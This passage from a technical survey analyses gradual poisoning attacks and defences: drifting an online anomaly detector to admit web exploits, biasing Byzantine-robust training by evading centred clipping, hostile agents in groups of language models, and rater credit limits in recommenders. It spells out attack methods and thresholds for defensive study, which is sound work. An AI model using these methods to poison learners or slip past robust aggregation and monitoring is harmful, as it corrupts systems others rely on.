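Each rejected honest request is a false alarm, so a defender can watch for this failure. Kloft and Laskov add a rule that if the detector would reject more than a share $\alpha$ of honest traffic, it returns to a safe centre, which in their model is the original $c_0$.

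While the rule is satisfied, rejections can weaken the honest pull in only two ways. At most a share $\alpha$ of honest points goes missing, so the pull keeps at least $1-\alpha$ of its strength. The remaining honest points may no longer average to $c_0$, because the missing ones came mostly from one side. But no honest point is more than one radius from $c_0$, so this shifts the average by at most $\alpha$ radii. Putting both into the equation for the expected displacement gives

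$$E(D_{i+1}) \le \left(1-\frac{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}{n}\right)E(D_i) + \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{n}$$

and therefore, however long the attack lasts,

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $1-\nu$ gives $\left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}+\alpha\right)/(1-\alpha)$, so a small $\alpha$ adds roughly $\alpha$ radii to the old ceiling. With $\nu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.058. The proof also requires honest data to be symmetric around $c_0$ along the direction of attack, so that a reset doesn't itself shift the centre towards the exploit.

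How early the reset fires depends on how the honest data is spread. In the evenly spread example, a limit of 0.5% stops the centre at a displacement of 0.01, far below the general bound. If all honest points lay within 0.1 radii of $c_0$, the detector would reject none of them until the centre had moved by 0.9, and an exploit just outside the edge would be accepted long before any false alarm. The honest pull would then be the only protection. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* reports a comparable failure in simulated robots, where some agents broke down under gradual drift before any detector fired.

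### Twenty exploits against a web server

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on ten days of web traffic from a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST. They randomly drew 2,950 of 145,069 requests as honest data and used 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for authorized penetration testing, as attacks. They described each request by its three-byte sequences and set the radius so that the detector rejected 0.1% of honest requests.

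In the first experiment, the attacker sent all the traffic to a detector with 250 stored points and the nearest-point rule. Getting each exploit accepted took replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored points, or 5 to 88 requests. The displacement grew linearly, at about half the theoretical speed for the plain window. Part of the shortfall arose because the requests were hard to build, since most combinations of byte counts don't correspond to any real request. The attacker can get close to the combination it needs by joining pieces of ordinary requests and hiding the result in a part of the message that the server ignores, but the joined requests are long, which might draw attention.

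They then calculated the smallest attacker share that would get each exploit in. If an exploit lies $D$ radii outside the region, the ceiling $\nu/(1-\nu)$ reaches it when

$$\nu = \frac{D}{1+D}$$

The exploits were only 0.058 to 0.179 radii from the edge, so the critical shares were small, ranging from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the twenty exploits needed at least 13%, and the other five needed less than 10%.

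At such short distances, the difference between logarithmic and linear growth almost disappears. With $n = 1000$, the farthest exploit takes 179 hostile requests against the fixed window and about 196 against unlimited memory. Unlimited memory protects the server only if it already holds a lot of honest data. After a million honest requests, the same exploit would take 196,000 hostile requests, but the detector would also need hundreds of thousands of honest requests to adapt to a real change in traffic.

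Simulated attacks agreed with the predicted shares. The farthest exploit, which targeted the WebDAV component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, had a predicted threshold of 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The nearest exploit, which targeted a mail server's administration page, had a predicted threshold of 5.5%. It failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

These thresholds leave out the small amount that $\alpha$ adds to the ceiling. With the 0.5% false-alarm limit that Kloft and Laskov recommend, the bound guarantees safety up to slightly smaller shares, 14.8% for the farthest exploit and 5.0% for the nearest.

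The bound also limits only the average displacement, but the attacker needs the exploit to fit just once. With a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, the displacement varies by about 0.005 radii around its average of 0.053 because hostile and honest requests arrive in random order, even if every honest point sits exactly at $c_0$. The nearest exploit is at 0.058. In this model the attacker knows the detector's state, and so could wait for a favourable moment to send the exploit. A window of 100,000 would make the fluctuations ten times smaller, but the detector would take a hundred times as long to follow real change.

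### An attacker share that nobody enforces

The guarantee depends on $\nu$, the attacker's share of the traffic, and nothing in the detector limits it. Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker would find it extremely expensive to generate 5 to 20% of the traffic on a highly visible site. But the site they measured received only about 14,500 honest requests a day, so an attacker could have reached a 15.2% share with 2,600 requests a day, or one every 33 seconds. On a site with a hundred million honest requests a day, the same share would take about 18 million. An operator could cap each sender's requests, but an attacker with many Sybil identities could stay under every cap.

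The proof assumes that hostile points arrive at random among honest ones, so the limit on the attacker's share of traffic must also hold over short periods, as with the streaming median. On the Fraunhofer site, 5% of a day's traffic is about 760 requests. With a window of 1,000, an attacker who sent them one after another during a quiet hour could move the centre by up to 0.76 radii, more than four times the distance to the farthest exploit.

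Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data for, say, 24 hours before the detector learns from it, to get a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. This precaution could be adapted to this problem by also shuffling the stored requests before learning, which would spread a burst among the day's honest traffic, as the proof assumes. However, the detector would always learn from traffic a day late.

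### When honest traffic really changes

The analysis assumes that the average of honest traffic never changes. But a fixed window was used, and linear growth accepted, because honest traffic does change. If the average changes, the centre should move too, so its displacement from $c_0$ no longer measures only the attacker's effect.

A real change in traffic can also make an attack easier. Suppose honest traffic shifts by 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit and the detector correctly follows. The attacker then has 0.079 radii left to cover, and the share it needs falls from 15.2% to 7.3%. A site would therefore have to remeasure its critical shares after every such change.

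It would help if the detector could tell a real change from a planted one. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argue that existing drift detectors, which monitor a stream for changes in its statistics, cannot do this because they measure how different the new data are, not what the data contain. An attacker can send scattered corrupted examples, or a coherent set that looks like a genuine new pattern and passes outlier filters. During a stable period, the coherent set can make a system adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, it can contradict the honest data and slow adaptation. The paper proposes a detector that learns the structure of the stream. Korycki and Krawczyk expect hostile examples to make up only a small part of the stream, which is again an assumption about the attacker's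 share.

Experiments on network traffic from connected devices also suggest that drift alarms are a poor guide to poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) compares the timing of a drift detector's alarms with the positions of the poisoned samples. In one run with 40% poisoning by added noise, only one of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned sample. When the attack flipped labels instead, no alarm in any run fell on a poisoned sample. This is a strict test, since an alarm may come after the samples that caused it. Still, a defender who examined only the samples at each alarm would have missed almost all the poisoned ones.

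### Resets that an attacker triggers

The reset rule depends on the number of false alarms, which Kloft and Laskov could measure in their experiments using 500 requests they knew to be legitimate. The operator of a live system sees alarms without knowing which are false. If the operator counts them all, anyone can trigger a reset by sending strange requests. On the Fraunhofer site, normal operation at a 0.1% false-alarm rate produced about 15 alarms a day, and a 0.5% limit allows about 73. About 60 strange requests a day would therefore exceed the limit.

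A forced reset stops the detector from learning, but it does not let the exploit in, because $c_0$ is a safe state. In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov also switch learning off for a time after each reset, so a small daily supply of junk could keep the detector frozen. As honest traffic moved away from $c_0$, the false alarms it caused would accumulate until the operator turned the detector off. Kloft and Laskov mention junk traffic with this aim, calling it a "red herring" attack, but do not analyze it.

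If the rate were measured on a stored set of honest requests, junk couldn't affect it, because junk never enters the set. But when real traffic changes and the centre correctly follows, the stored requests become outdated and start to fall outside the region, so the rule undoes legitimate learning. In the evenly spread example, a 0.5% limit would trigger a reset after a real shift of just over 0.01 radii. With a set of 500 requests, the measurement is also coarse, since 0.5% of the set is 2.5 requests.

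If the operator instead keeps the set fresh, the detector will exceed the false-alarm limit even at the safe state $c_0$ once honest traffic has moved far enough. Every reset then returns the detector to a state that fails the test, so the operator has to replace $c_0$ from time to time.

Saving the current centre as the new safe state is less dangerous here than it was for the vendor's score. Only the reference pulled the vendor's score back, so moving the reference moved the ceiling. Honest traffic pulls the detector's centre towards the honest average wherever the safe state is, so repeated saves do not raise the ceiling for an attacker with 5% of the traffic. The exception is a centre saved during a burst, when it is already so far out that the detector rejects most honest requests. Each reset then returns the centre to where honest traffic pulls it back most weakly. An operator can avoid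 this by checking a candidate centre against recent traffic from senders it has reason to trust, or by rebuilding the centre from a log that the attacker cannot edit.

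## Byzantine-robust training: clipping and attacks spread over many rounds

The anomaly detector judged each request without using the sender's history, so it could not detect one sender repeatedly pushing in the same direction. When many machines train a model together, the system usually knows which machine sent what and can use that record. The persistent state here is the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, which a few hostile machines may try to shift over thousands of rounds.

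### How a server combines updates

In distributed training, a server stores the parameters $x$, and each worker holds its own data. In every round, the server sends out $x$, and each worker computes a gradient on a small random batch of its data. The gradient is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so the server combines the workers' gradients into one vector $g_t$ and takes a small step of size $\eta$ the other way:

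$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Phone keyboards learn to predict words in a version called federated learning, which leaves each user's data on the phone.

A Byzantine worker may send any vector at all, and researchers usually assume that it knows what the honest workers are sending. If the server takes a plain average of $n$ updates, a single Byzantine worker can shift the result by any amount it likes by sending $n$ times that amount. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, review four common replacements for the average, where $\delta$ is the attacker share:

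- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the workers' values for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, and here it drops the $\delta n$ largest and the $\delta n$ smallest values.
- Krum picks one worker's entire update. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest $n - \delta n - 2$ others, and it keeps the update with the smallest total. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, it uses the 18 nearest.
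- The geometric median is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance $\sum_i \lVert v - x_i\rVert$ to all the updates. Every update pulls on $v$ with equal strength, however far away it is, and $v$ rests where the pulls cancel.

For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, but with more parameters it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three workers send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, while the geometric median is their average, $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$.

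Some of these rules fail even when nobody attacks. If an odd number of honest workers each send $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the correct average is 0, but the median and Krum always return $+1$ or $-1$. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained models on handwritten digits, with half the examples showing one digit, a quarter another, and so on. The models trained with Krum or either kind of median learned only the two most common digits and stayed at 75% accuracy, because these rules treated the gradients for rarer digits as outliers.

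### A small bias in every round

The "a little is enough" attack (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) hides hostile gradients within the normal variation of honest ones. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Suppose five of 25 workers are Byzantine and the server uses the coordinate-wise median, which is the 13th value in order. The attackers need eight honest values to lie further from the honest mean than their own, on the same side. If honest noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they can expect this when they place their value $0.25\sigma$ from the mean. The median then falls on or near the hostile values, which do not look unusual because four fifths of honest values lie further from the mean.

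What this does to the model depends on how strongly the honest gradients pull back. Take one parameter with loss $\mu x^2/2$, so that the honest gradient is $\mu x$ on average and the best value is 0. If the attackers shift the combined gradient by $-0.25\sigma$ in every round, the parameter stops moving where

$$\mu x = 0.25\sigma, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{0.25\sigma}{\mu}$$

This ceiling has the same form as the vendor's ceiling $c/\lambda$, with the curvature $\mu$ of the loss in place of the pull $\lambda$. It is very high where the loss is nearly flat, because $\mu$ is close to zero there, and if the loss is completely flat, the parameter drifts by $0.25\eta\sigma$ per round for as long as the attack continues.

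The attack does its damage by repeating a bias in the same direction over many rounds. Özfatura and colleagues ran it against the trimmed mean and then reversed the bias in every other round. Each bias was as large as before, but the biases cancelled out and training proceeded normally.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every aggregation method that ignores which worker sent which update has this weakness. Even when the loss has curvature $\mu$ everywhere, attackers can leave such a method with an excess loss of order at least $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however many rounds it runs. This error grows without bound as $\mu$ shrinks, so a rule that limits the attackers' influence in every round can still let the model diverge.

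For example, suppose that in every round about a tenth of the updates are $+3$ and the rest are 0. The correct average is 0.3 if all workers are honest and each draws a $+3$ a tenth of the time, but it is 0 if a fixed tenth of the workers are attackers who send nearly all the $+3$s. A server that receives only unlabelled updates must treat the two cases identically, so its estimate is wrong in at least one of them. A server that keeps a record for each worker can distinguish them, because in the first case the $+3$s come from different workers each round.

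### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues use this record through worker momentum. Each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, this averages over roughly the last 100 gradients. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, its standard deviation falls to about 7% of the original, but a bias that always points the same way does not average out. The previously hidden shift of $0.25\sigma$ is now 3.6 standard deviations of the honest noise. The attackers would have to reduce it to about $0.018\sigma$ to keep it equally well hidden.

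The server then combines the running averages by centred clipping. It starts from a centre $v$, by default the combined update from the previous round, and moves it to

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is now the vector that worker $i$ sent. An update within distance $\tau$ of the centre counts in full. The server shortens a more distant one to length $\tau$ and keeps its direction. No term in the sum is therefore longer than $\tau$, and $\delta n$ attackers together contribute at most

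$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot \delta n \cdot \tau = \delta\tau$$

With five attackers among 25 workers, this is $0.2\tau$.

That is only a per-step bound, and the attackers can push by $\delta\tau$ again in the next round. What stops the centre from running away is that honest updates pull it back. Suppose that all honest workers send the same vector and the centre is a distance $d$ from it, with $d$ below $\tau$. The honest workers pull by $(1-\delta)d$ and the attackers push by at most $\delta\tau$, so the centre settles no further away than

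$$d = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\tau$$

This has the same form as the anomaly detector's ceiling. But the detector rejected honest traffic once its centre had moved too far, whereas clipping only shortens distant honest updates. Even when they are far away, the honest updates pull by $(1-\delta)\tau$, which exceeds the attackers' push whenever $\delta$ is below one half.

An error of $\delta\tau/(1-\delta)$ in the combined update would still bias the parameters, as the median did. The error vanishes only if the server shrinks $\tau$ as momentum reduces the noise in honest updates, so clipping and momentum depend on each other.

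Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most of the attacks, and eleven were in one attack. Momentum improved nearly every aggregation rule. Centred clipping with momentum usually did best, and often did nearly as well as training without attackers.

### What the convergence proof needs

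After $T$ rounds, the average squared length of the honest gradient is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

which goes to zero as $T$ grows, even if the attack never stops. Extra honest workers help only up to a point. With a tenth of workers hostile, going from 10 workers to 1,000 reduces this quantity by less than 30%.

The proof requires honest workers to draw their data from the same distribution and to send gradients that are correct on average, with independent noise of limited variance. The loss must be smooth, meaning its gradient cannot change abruptly, and the server must choose the step size and momentum together. For centred clipping, the proof covers attacker shares up to 10% and allows a squared error of up to $4000\,\delta$ times the honest spread. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce that constant, so the theorem shows how the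 error scales but does not give a useful figure for a real system.

The Byzantine workers must also stay the same throughout training. If different workers could be Byzantine in each round, records of past behaviour would be useless, and the lower bound of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. An attacker that can replace its workers with new Sybil identities escapes its history, as a blocked agent does by returning under another name.

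Systems with many workers often use only a few in each round, which gives attackers another way to gain control briefly. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine and the server picks five at random, Byzantine workers form a majority in about one round in 27 and can then set the median to any value. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) analyses clipping for this case. Clipping keeps the damage from such a round finite, but the server has to take smaller steps to compensate.

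Convergence here means that the honest gradient shrinks to zero. A neural network's loss can have many points where this happens, and the theorem doesn't rule out attackers influencing which one the model reaches. The theorem therefore limits the model's distance from some point where honest training could settle, which is weaker than limiting its distance from where honest input alone would have put it. Karimireddy and colleagues also set aside backdoors, where a model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

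The step size in the theorem shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows, which is awkward for an agent that must keep learning indefinitely. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) also gives a bound for a fixed step size. This bound holds for any number of rounds but includes a permanent noise term proportional to the step size, so a larger step size lets the agent adapt faster but loosens the bound on its error.

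### An attack built around the clipping centre

Centred clipping measures how far each update is from a centre, the previous combined update. Özfatura and colleagues noticed that earlier attackers had aimed near the current honest average instead, so clipping removed part of their effect. But workers receive the model in every round, so anyone who knows the step size can work out the centre from how the model changed since the last round. An attacker can therefore place its updates close to the centre, where clipping leaves them unchanged, and keep them pointing in a consistent direction over time.

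Clipping also ignores direction. In one comparison with momentum of 0.99, Özfatura and colleagues measured how closely updates aligned with the centre, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Hostile updates averaged 0.75 and honest ones averaged 0.3, so the honest workers looked more like outliers than the attackers did.

Tests of the attack used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and ran for 100 passes through the data. In the tests below, every worker had the same mix of classes, and the server used centred clipping with momentum of 0.99, a setting recommended for the defence.

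| Image set | Reported fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 5% to 7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | nearly 35% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 40% |

These results are consistent with the theorem. The attacker share was 20%, twice what the proof for centred clipping covers, and the limit of $\delta\tau$ per step still held because it follows from simple arithmetic. The attackers pushed as far as this limit allowed, in a consistent direction. Momentum even helped them by making the centre change slowly, which kept attacks built around it aligned from one round to the next.

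Özfatura and colleagues propose a repair that makes the centre hard to predict. The server sorts the workers by their similarity to the current centre and draws small mixed groups at random. It then clips each group's average around the centre, which it updates after every group. An attacker who knows the algorithm still cannot know the random draw when it sends its update. In their CIFAR-10 tests with momentum of 0.9, accuracy with the repaired version was close to accuracy without attackers. The evidence for the repair is experimental, though, as was the evidence that the original defence worked against the attacks known in 2021.

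### When honest workers disagree

So far, all honest workers have had similar data. If their data differ, an error remains that no record of past behaviour can remove.

Suppose ten hospitals jointly estimate a single number, and at most two of them are Byzantine. In every round, eight hospitals report 0 and two report 1. If the two that report 1 are honest and serve unusual patients, two of the hospitals that report 0 may be Byzantine, and the average over the honest hospitals is then $2/8 = 0.25$. If the two that report 1 are the attackers, the honest average is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them.

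Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a general bound. They describe the differences among honest workers by two numbers, $G$ and $B$. If $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of honest worker $i$ and $\nabla f$ is the average over all $h$ honest workers, then at every setting of the parameters

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_i \lVert \nabla f_i - \nabla f\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$$

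$G$ describes disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ describes disagreement that grows with distance from it. For an attacker share $\delta$ and curvature $\mu$, some problems leave every algorithm with an excess loss of at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta}\,G^2$$

In the hospital example, $B = 0$ and $G^2 = 0.1875$, and the formula gives 0.0078, exactly the loss from an error of 0.125.

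The denominator reaches zero at $\delta = 1/(2+B^2)$, where the error becomes unbounded. This breakdown point is the familiar one half when $B = 0$, but it falls to a third when $B^2 = 1$ and a fifth when $B^2 = 3$, so a system can tolerate fewer attackers when its honest workers differ more in this way.

Later work asks how much error particular aggregation rules add. The usual measure is a coefficient $\kappa$, which guarantees that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared spread of the honest updates. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, collect formulas for the coefficients that researchers have proved. For 20 workers they give these values:

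| Rule | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 20% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.5 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Centred clipping | 5.5 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Best possible | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

These guarantees rank the rules differently than experiments do. Centred clipping has the largest coefficient at 10% and 20% but did best in most of the 2021 tests.

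Shi and colleagues proved that the honest gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below a length of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$ when $B = 0$, and they found methods that reach this floor. Ruan and colleagues extended the result to any $B$. In their analysis, worker momentum removes the lasting error from random noise if the step size shrinks as the planned training gets longer, but the squared gradient keeps a floor of order

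$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

With a tenth of workers hostile, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 1 raises the floor for the trimmed mean from about $0.8\,G^2$ to more than $5\,G^2$, ignoring constant factors. To prove that the floor is unavoidable, Ruan and colleagues constructed an aggregation rule that makes a small error in every round, within the limit $\kappa$ allows. The errors add up to a steady drift, so the model ends up minimising a slightly different loss. No better guarantee can therefore follow from $\kappa$ alone, although a particular rule with the same $\kappa$ might do better.

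In experiments with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, momentum improved accuracy under every attack but never closed the gap to a server that averaged only honest updates. Part of the gap remained in runs with no attackers but the same differences in data.

### Agreement without a server

Agents that exchange values without a server can obtain a long-run bound by trimming. Each agent holds a number and assumes that at most $F$ of its neighbours are Byzantine. In every round, it discards up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own.

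With $F = 1$, an agent that holds 10 and receives 9, 11, 12 and 1000 from its neighbours drops 9 and 1000, then moves to 11, the average of 10, 11 and 12. If the attacker sends 11.9 instead of 1000, the agent drops the honest 12 and keeps the hostile 11.9. The agent keeps a hostile value only if it has dropped an honest value at least as extreme. Everything it keeps therefore lies between the lowest and highest honest values, and so does its new average. This means the highest honest value can never rise and the lowest can never fall, however long the attack lasts.

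Honest agents stay in this range on any network, but they need enough connections to agree on one value. The usual condition, from LeBlanc and colleagues (2013), is robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. Without enough outside neighbours, two groups could each discard everything the other sent and disagree forever. Trimming can cut up to $2F$ incoming links per agent, and each link lost per agent lowers the robustness by at most one. A $(2F+1)$-robust network therefore stays connected enough for information to spread. Seven fully connected agents form a 4-robust network, which is enough for $F = 1$.

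The guarantee allows attackers to move the agreed value to the edge of the honest range. It also covers only agents that merge what they already hold, so an honest agent that keeps learning from poisoned web pages can widen the range.

### Groups of language models

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this trimming to language models that solve problems together. Each agent writes an answer, sends it to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers among those it scored below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. Agents trim only from the low end, so $(F+1)$-robustness is enough to keep the network connected.

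They compared this with an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports for itself, which a hostile agent can set to 100%. In the hardest test, four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents and three hostile agents worked on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. The honest agents solved every problem on their own. After six rounds of discussion, their accuracy was 93% with the new method and 10% with the earlier one. Trimming prevented most of the damage, but these agents would have done better without any discussion. Weaker models did improve. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, with one hostile agent among seven and every agent connected to every other, accuracy rose from 42% to 55% for small models and from 68% to 72% for somewhat larger ones.

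Here, the counterpart of the honest range is a range of scores. A reliable agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, so a wrong answer passes if the agent finds it convincing. The hostile agents in the experiments sent prepared answers from a weaker model, along with false confidence scores, so the experiments didn't test attackers who write persuasive wrong answers.

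Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, use the geometric median to choose among answers. Evaluators score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency, and the system selects the answer with the highest combined score. In a test on one question, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a hostile answer and zero to the honest answers. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but chose the hostile answer with seven.

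Disagreement among the honest evaluators may explain why the method fails even though the attackers are a minority, seven out of fifteen. Each evaluator pulls on the geometric median with a strength of 1, so seven attackers with identical scores pull with a combined strength of 7. Eight honest evaluators who fault an answer on different criteria pull in slightly different directions, and if their combined pull is weaker than 7, the median equals the attackers' score. Jo and Park warn that wide variation among honest scores weakens the method, and suggest several rounds of debate to reduce the variation. Debate would also let hostile evaluators influence the honest ones, which brings back the problem of reporters who copy a published value.

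Agents that divide up a task are expected to disagree, because each has seen different evidence. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, point out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it knows something the others don't. They studied questions whose evidence was split among several specialists. Among 21 questions the group had answered correctly, removing one essential specialist changed the answer to 10. A rule that drops the report furthest from the rest could remove the same specialist, and, as with the two unusual hospitals, the reports alone may not show whether it is honest. The group would need other evidence, such as the document behind the specialist's claim.

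## Recommender systems that limit each rater's total influence

A recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict which films, articles or sellers somebody will like. People often try what it recommends and report how they liked it, so the system can find out which raters were right. The groups of language models lacked this kind of evidence. Resnick and Sami's *The influence limiter* (2007) uses these reports to set how far each rater may move a prediction.

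### How a rater earns influence

The Influence Limiter works for one target user at a time and keeps a credit balance for every rater. The operator first chooses $n$, the number of false identities the system should withstand, and $c$, the total damage they may cause. The system then does the following:

1. It gives each new rater a credit of $c/n$.
2. When a rater rates an item, it records the prediction before and after the rating, and limits the change so that the possible damage is no more than the rater's credit.
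3. If the target user later rates the same item, it checks whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate. It adds any improvement to the rater's credit and subtracts any damage.

In a simplified version, let the prediction $q$ be the probability that the target user will like an item, and let $y$ be 1 if the user does and 0 otherwise. The error is $(y-q)^2$. A rater with credit $R$ moves the prediction towards 1 or 0 by a fraction $R$ of the remaining distance, or all the way if $R$ is 1 or more. The error is convex in $q$ and never exceeds 1, so this move cannot raise it by more than $R$. The credit therefore never falls below zero.

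With $n = 10$ and $c = 1$, a new rater starts with a credit of 0.1. Suppose every item starts with a prediction of 0.5 and the new rater praises a good item. The prediction rises to 0.55, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, and the rater's credit grows to about 0.15. The table follows an accurate rater, who always praises good items, and an attacker, who praises three good items and then praises bad ones. The two raters rate different items.

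| Rating | Accurate rater moves 0.5 to | Credit afterwards | Attacker moves 0.5 to | Credit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.66 (bad item) | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.57 (bad item) | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.53 (bad item) | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.51 (bad item) | 0.01 |

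After seven ratings, the accurate rater has full influence over a prediction. The attacker first improves predictions by 0.21 and can then do at most 0.31 of damage, however many bad items it praises. Its net damage is therefore at most 0.1, which equals its starting credit.

The same holds for any sequence of ratings. A rater's credit is $c/n$ plus the good it has done minus the damage. Credit cannot be negative, so the damage exceeds the good by at most $c/n$. An attacker with $n$ identities can therefore cause at most $c$ of net damage across all items, however long the attack lasts. Resnick and Sami prove this under mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy. They assume nothing about how many raters are honest, whereas the anomaly detector's ceiling depended on the attacker's share of the traffic.

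Raters earn credit only by changing a prediction. Once the prediction for a good film has reached 1, a thousand more accounts that praise it earn no credit. A rater who wants the most influence does best by rating honestly.

### What honest raters lose

The system limits honest newcomers as well as attackers, so it discards some of the information in honest ratings. In the simplified version, each correct rating multiplies a small credit by about 1.5, so the number of ratings a newcomer needs to reach full influence grows with the logarithm of $n/c$. With $c = 1$, a newcomer needs 7 correct ratings if $n$ is 10, 19 if $n$ is a thousand and 36 if $n$ is a million. Over those ratings, the system loses error reductions of about 0.8, 3.5 and 7.8, respectively. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the real algorithm discards from each honest rater is also at most of order $\log(n/c)$.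 A rater has to earn credit separately for each target user.

*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any recommender with such a guarantee must, in the worst case, incur a loss of the same order. A rough count of attackers who rate at random, as in the paper's proof, shows where the logarithm comes from. If $n$ attackers flip coins to rate items as good or bad, about $n/2^k$ of them will have a perfect record after $k$ ratings. Each can do a fixed amount of damage with its next guess if the system trusts it fully. To keep the total damage near $c$, the system must wait until $n/2^k$ is no larger than about $c$, which takes about $\log_2(n/c)$ ratings. With a thousand guessers, one is likely to get ten out of ten, so an honest newcomer with the same record cannot yet have full influence.

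The wait grows without limit as $n$ does, so an operator has to choose a finite $n$ and enforce it some other way. If an attacker creates a hundred identities in a system designed for ten, the possible damage is $10c$.

### Damage that the credit balance misses

The Influence Limiter compares each prediction with the one just before it, which can be very different from what honest raters alone would have produced. An attacker can exploit this by rating early. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* that when a system rewards early votes, false identities can rush to vote for items that would have attracted plenty of votes anyway.

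In the simplified version, this lets an attacker do damage indefinitely. Suppose the attacker has a credit of 1, and honest raters with full influence correctly rate every item. The attacker praises four good items before anyone else does, moving each prediction from 0.5 to 1 and earning 0.25 credit each time. Honest raters would have made the same changes a little later. The attacker then waits for honest raters to move the prediction for a bad item to 0, and moves it to 1. This uses up the credit it earned, and it can start again. Each cycle has a recorded net damage of zero but leaves one prediction in five completely wrong, whereas honest ratings alone would have made all five right.

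The guarantee still has some value here, because it stops an attacker from making the predictions much worse than they would be with no ratings at all. The total error on the five items is 1 under this attack, and it would have been 1.25 without any ratings. But the guarantee does not limit how far an attacker can move the predictions from what honest ratings alone would produce.

The measure also leaves out how a rating affects later predictions. Many recommenders give more weight to raters who seem to share the target user's taste, so a rating can change how the system uses other people's ratings. Resnick and Sami acknowledge this gap and note that an attacker can easily anticipate such effects when the recommender uses a well-known algorithm.

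A third problem is that the system can detect damage only if the target user rates the item. If an attacker lowers the prediction for a good film, the user may never watch it, and the attacker's credit stays the same. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias among the problems still to solve.

Delays in checking ratings can also increase the damage an attacker does. In the simplified version, an attacker with a credit of 0.1 could praise 50 bad items before the target user rated any of them. Each rating would do about 0.05 of damage, for a total of 2.6, unless the system set aside credit for every rating it had not yet checked.

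### DSybil: a few like-minded raters

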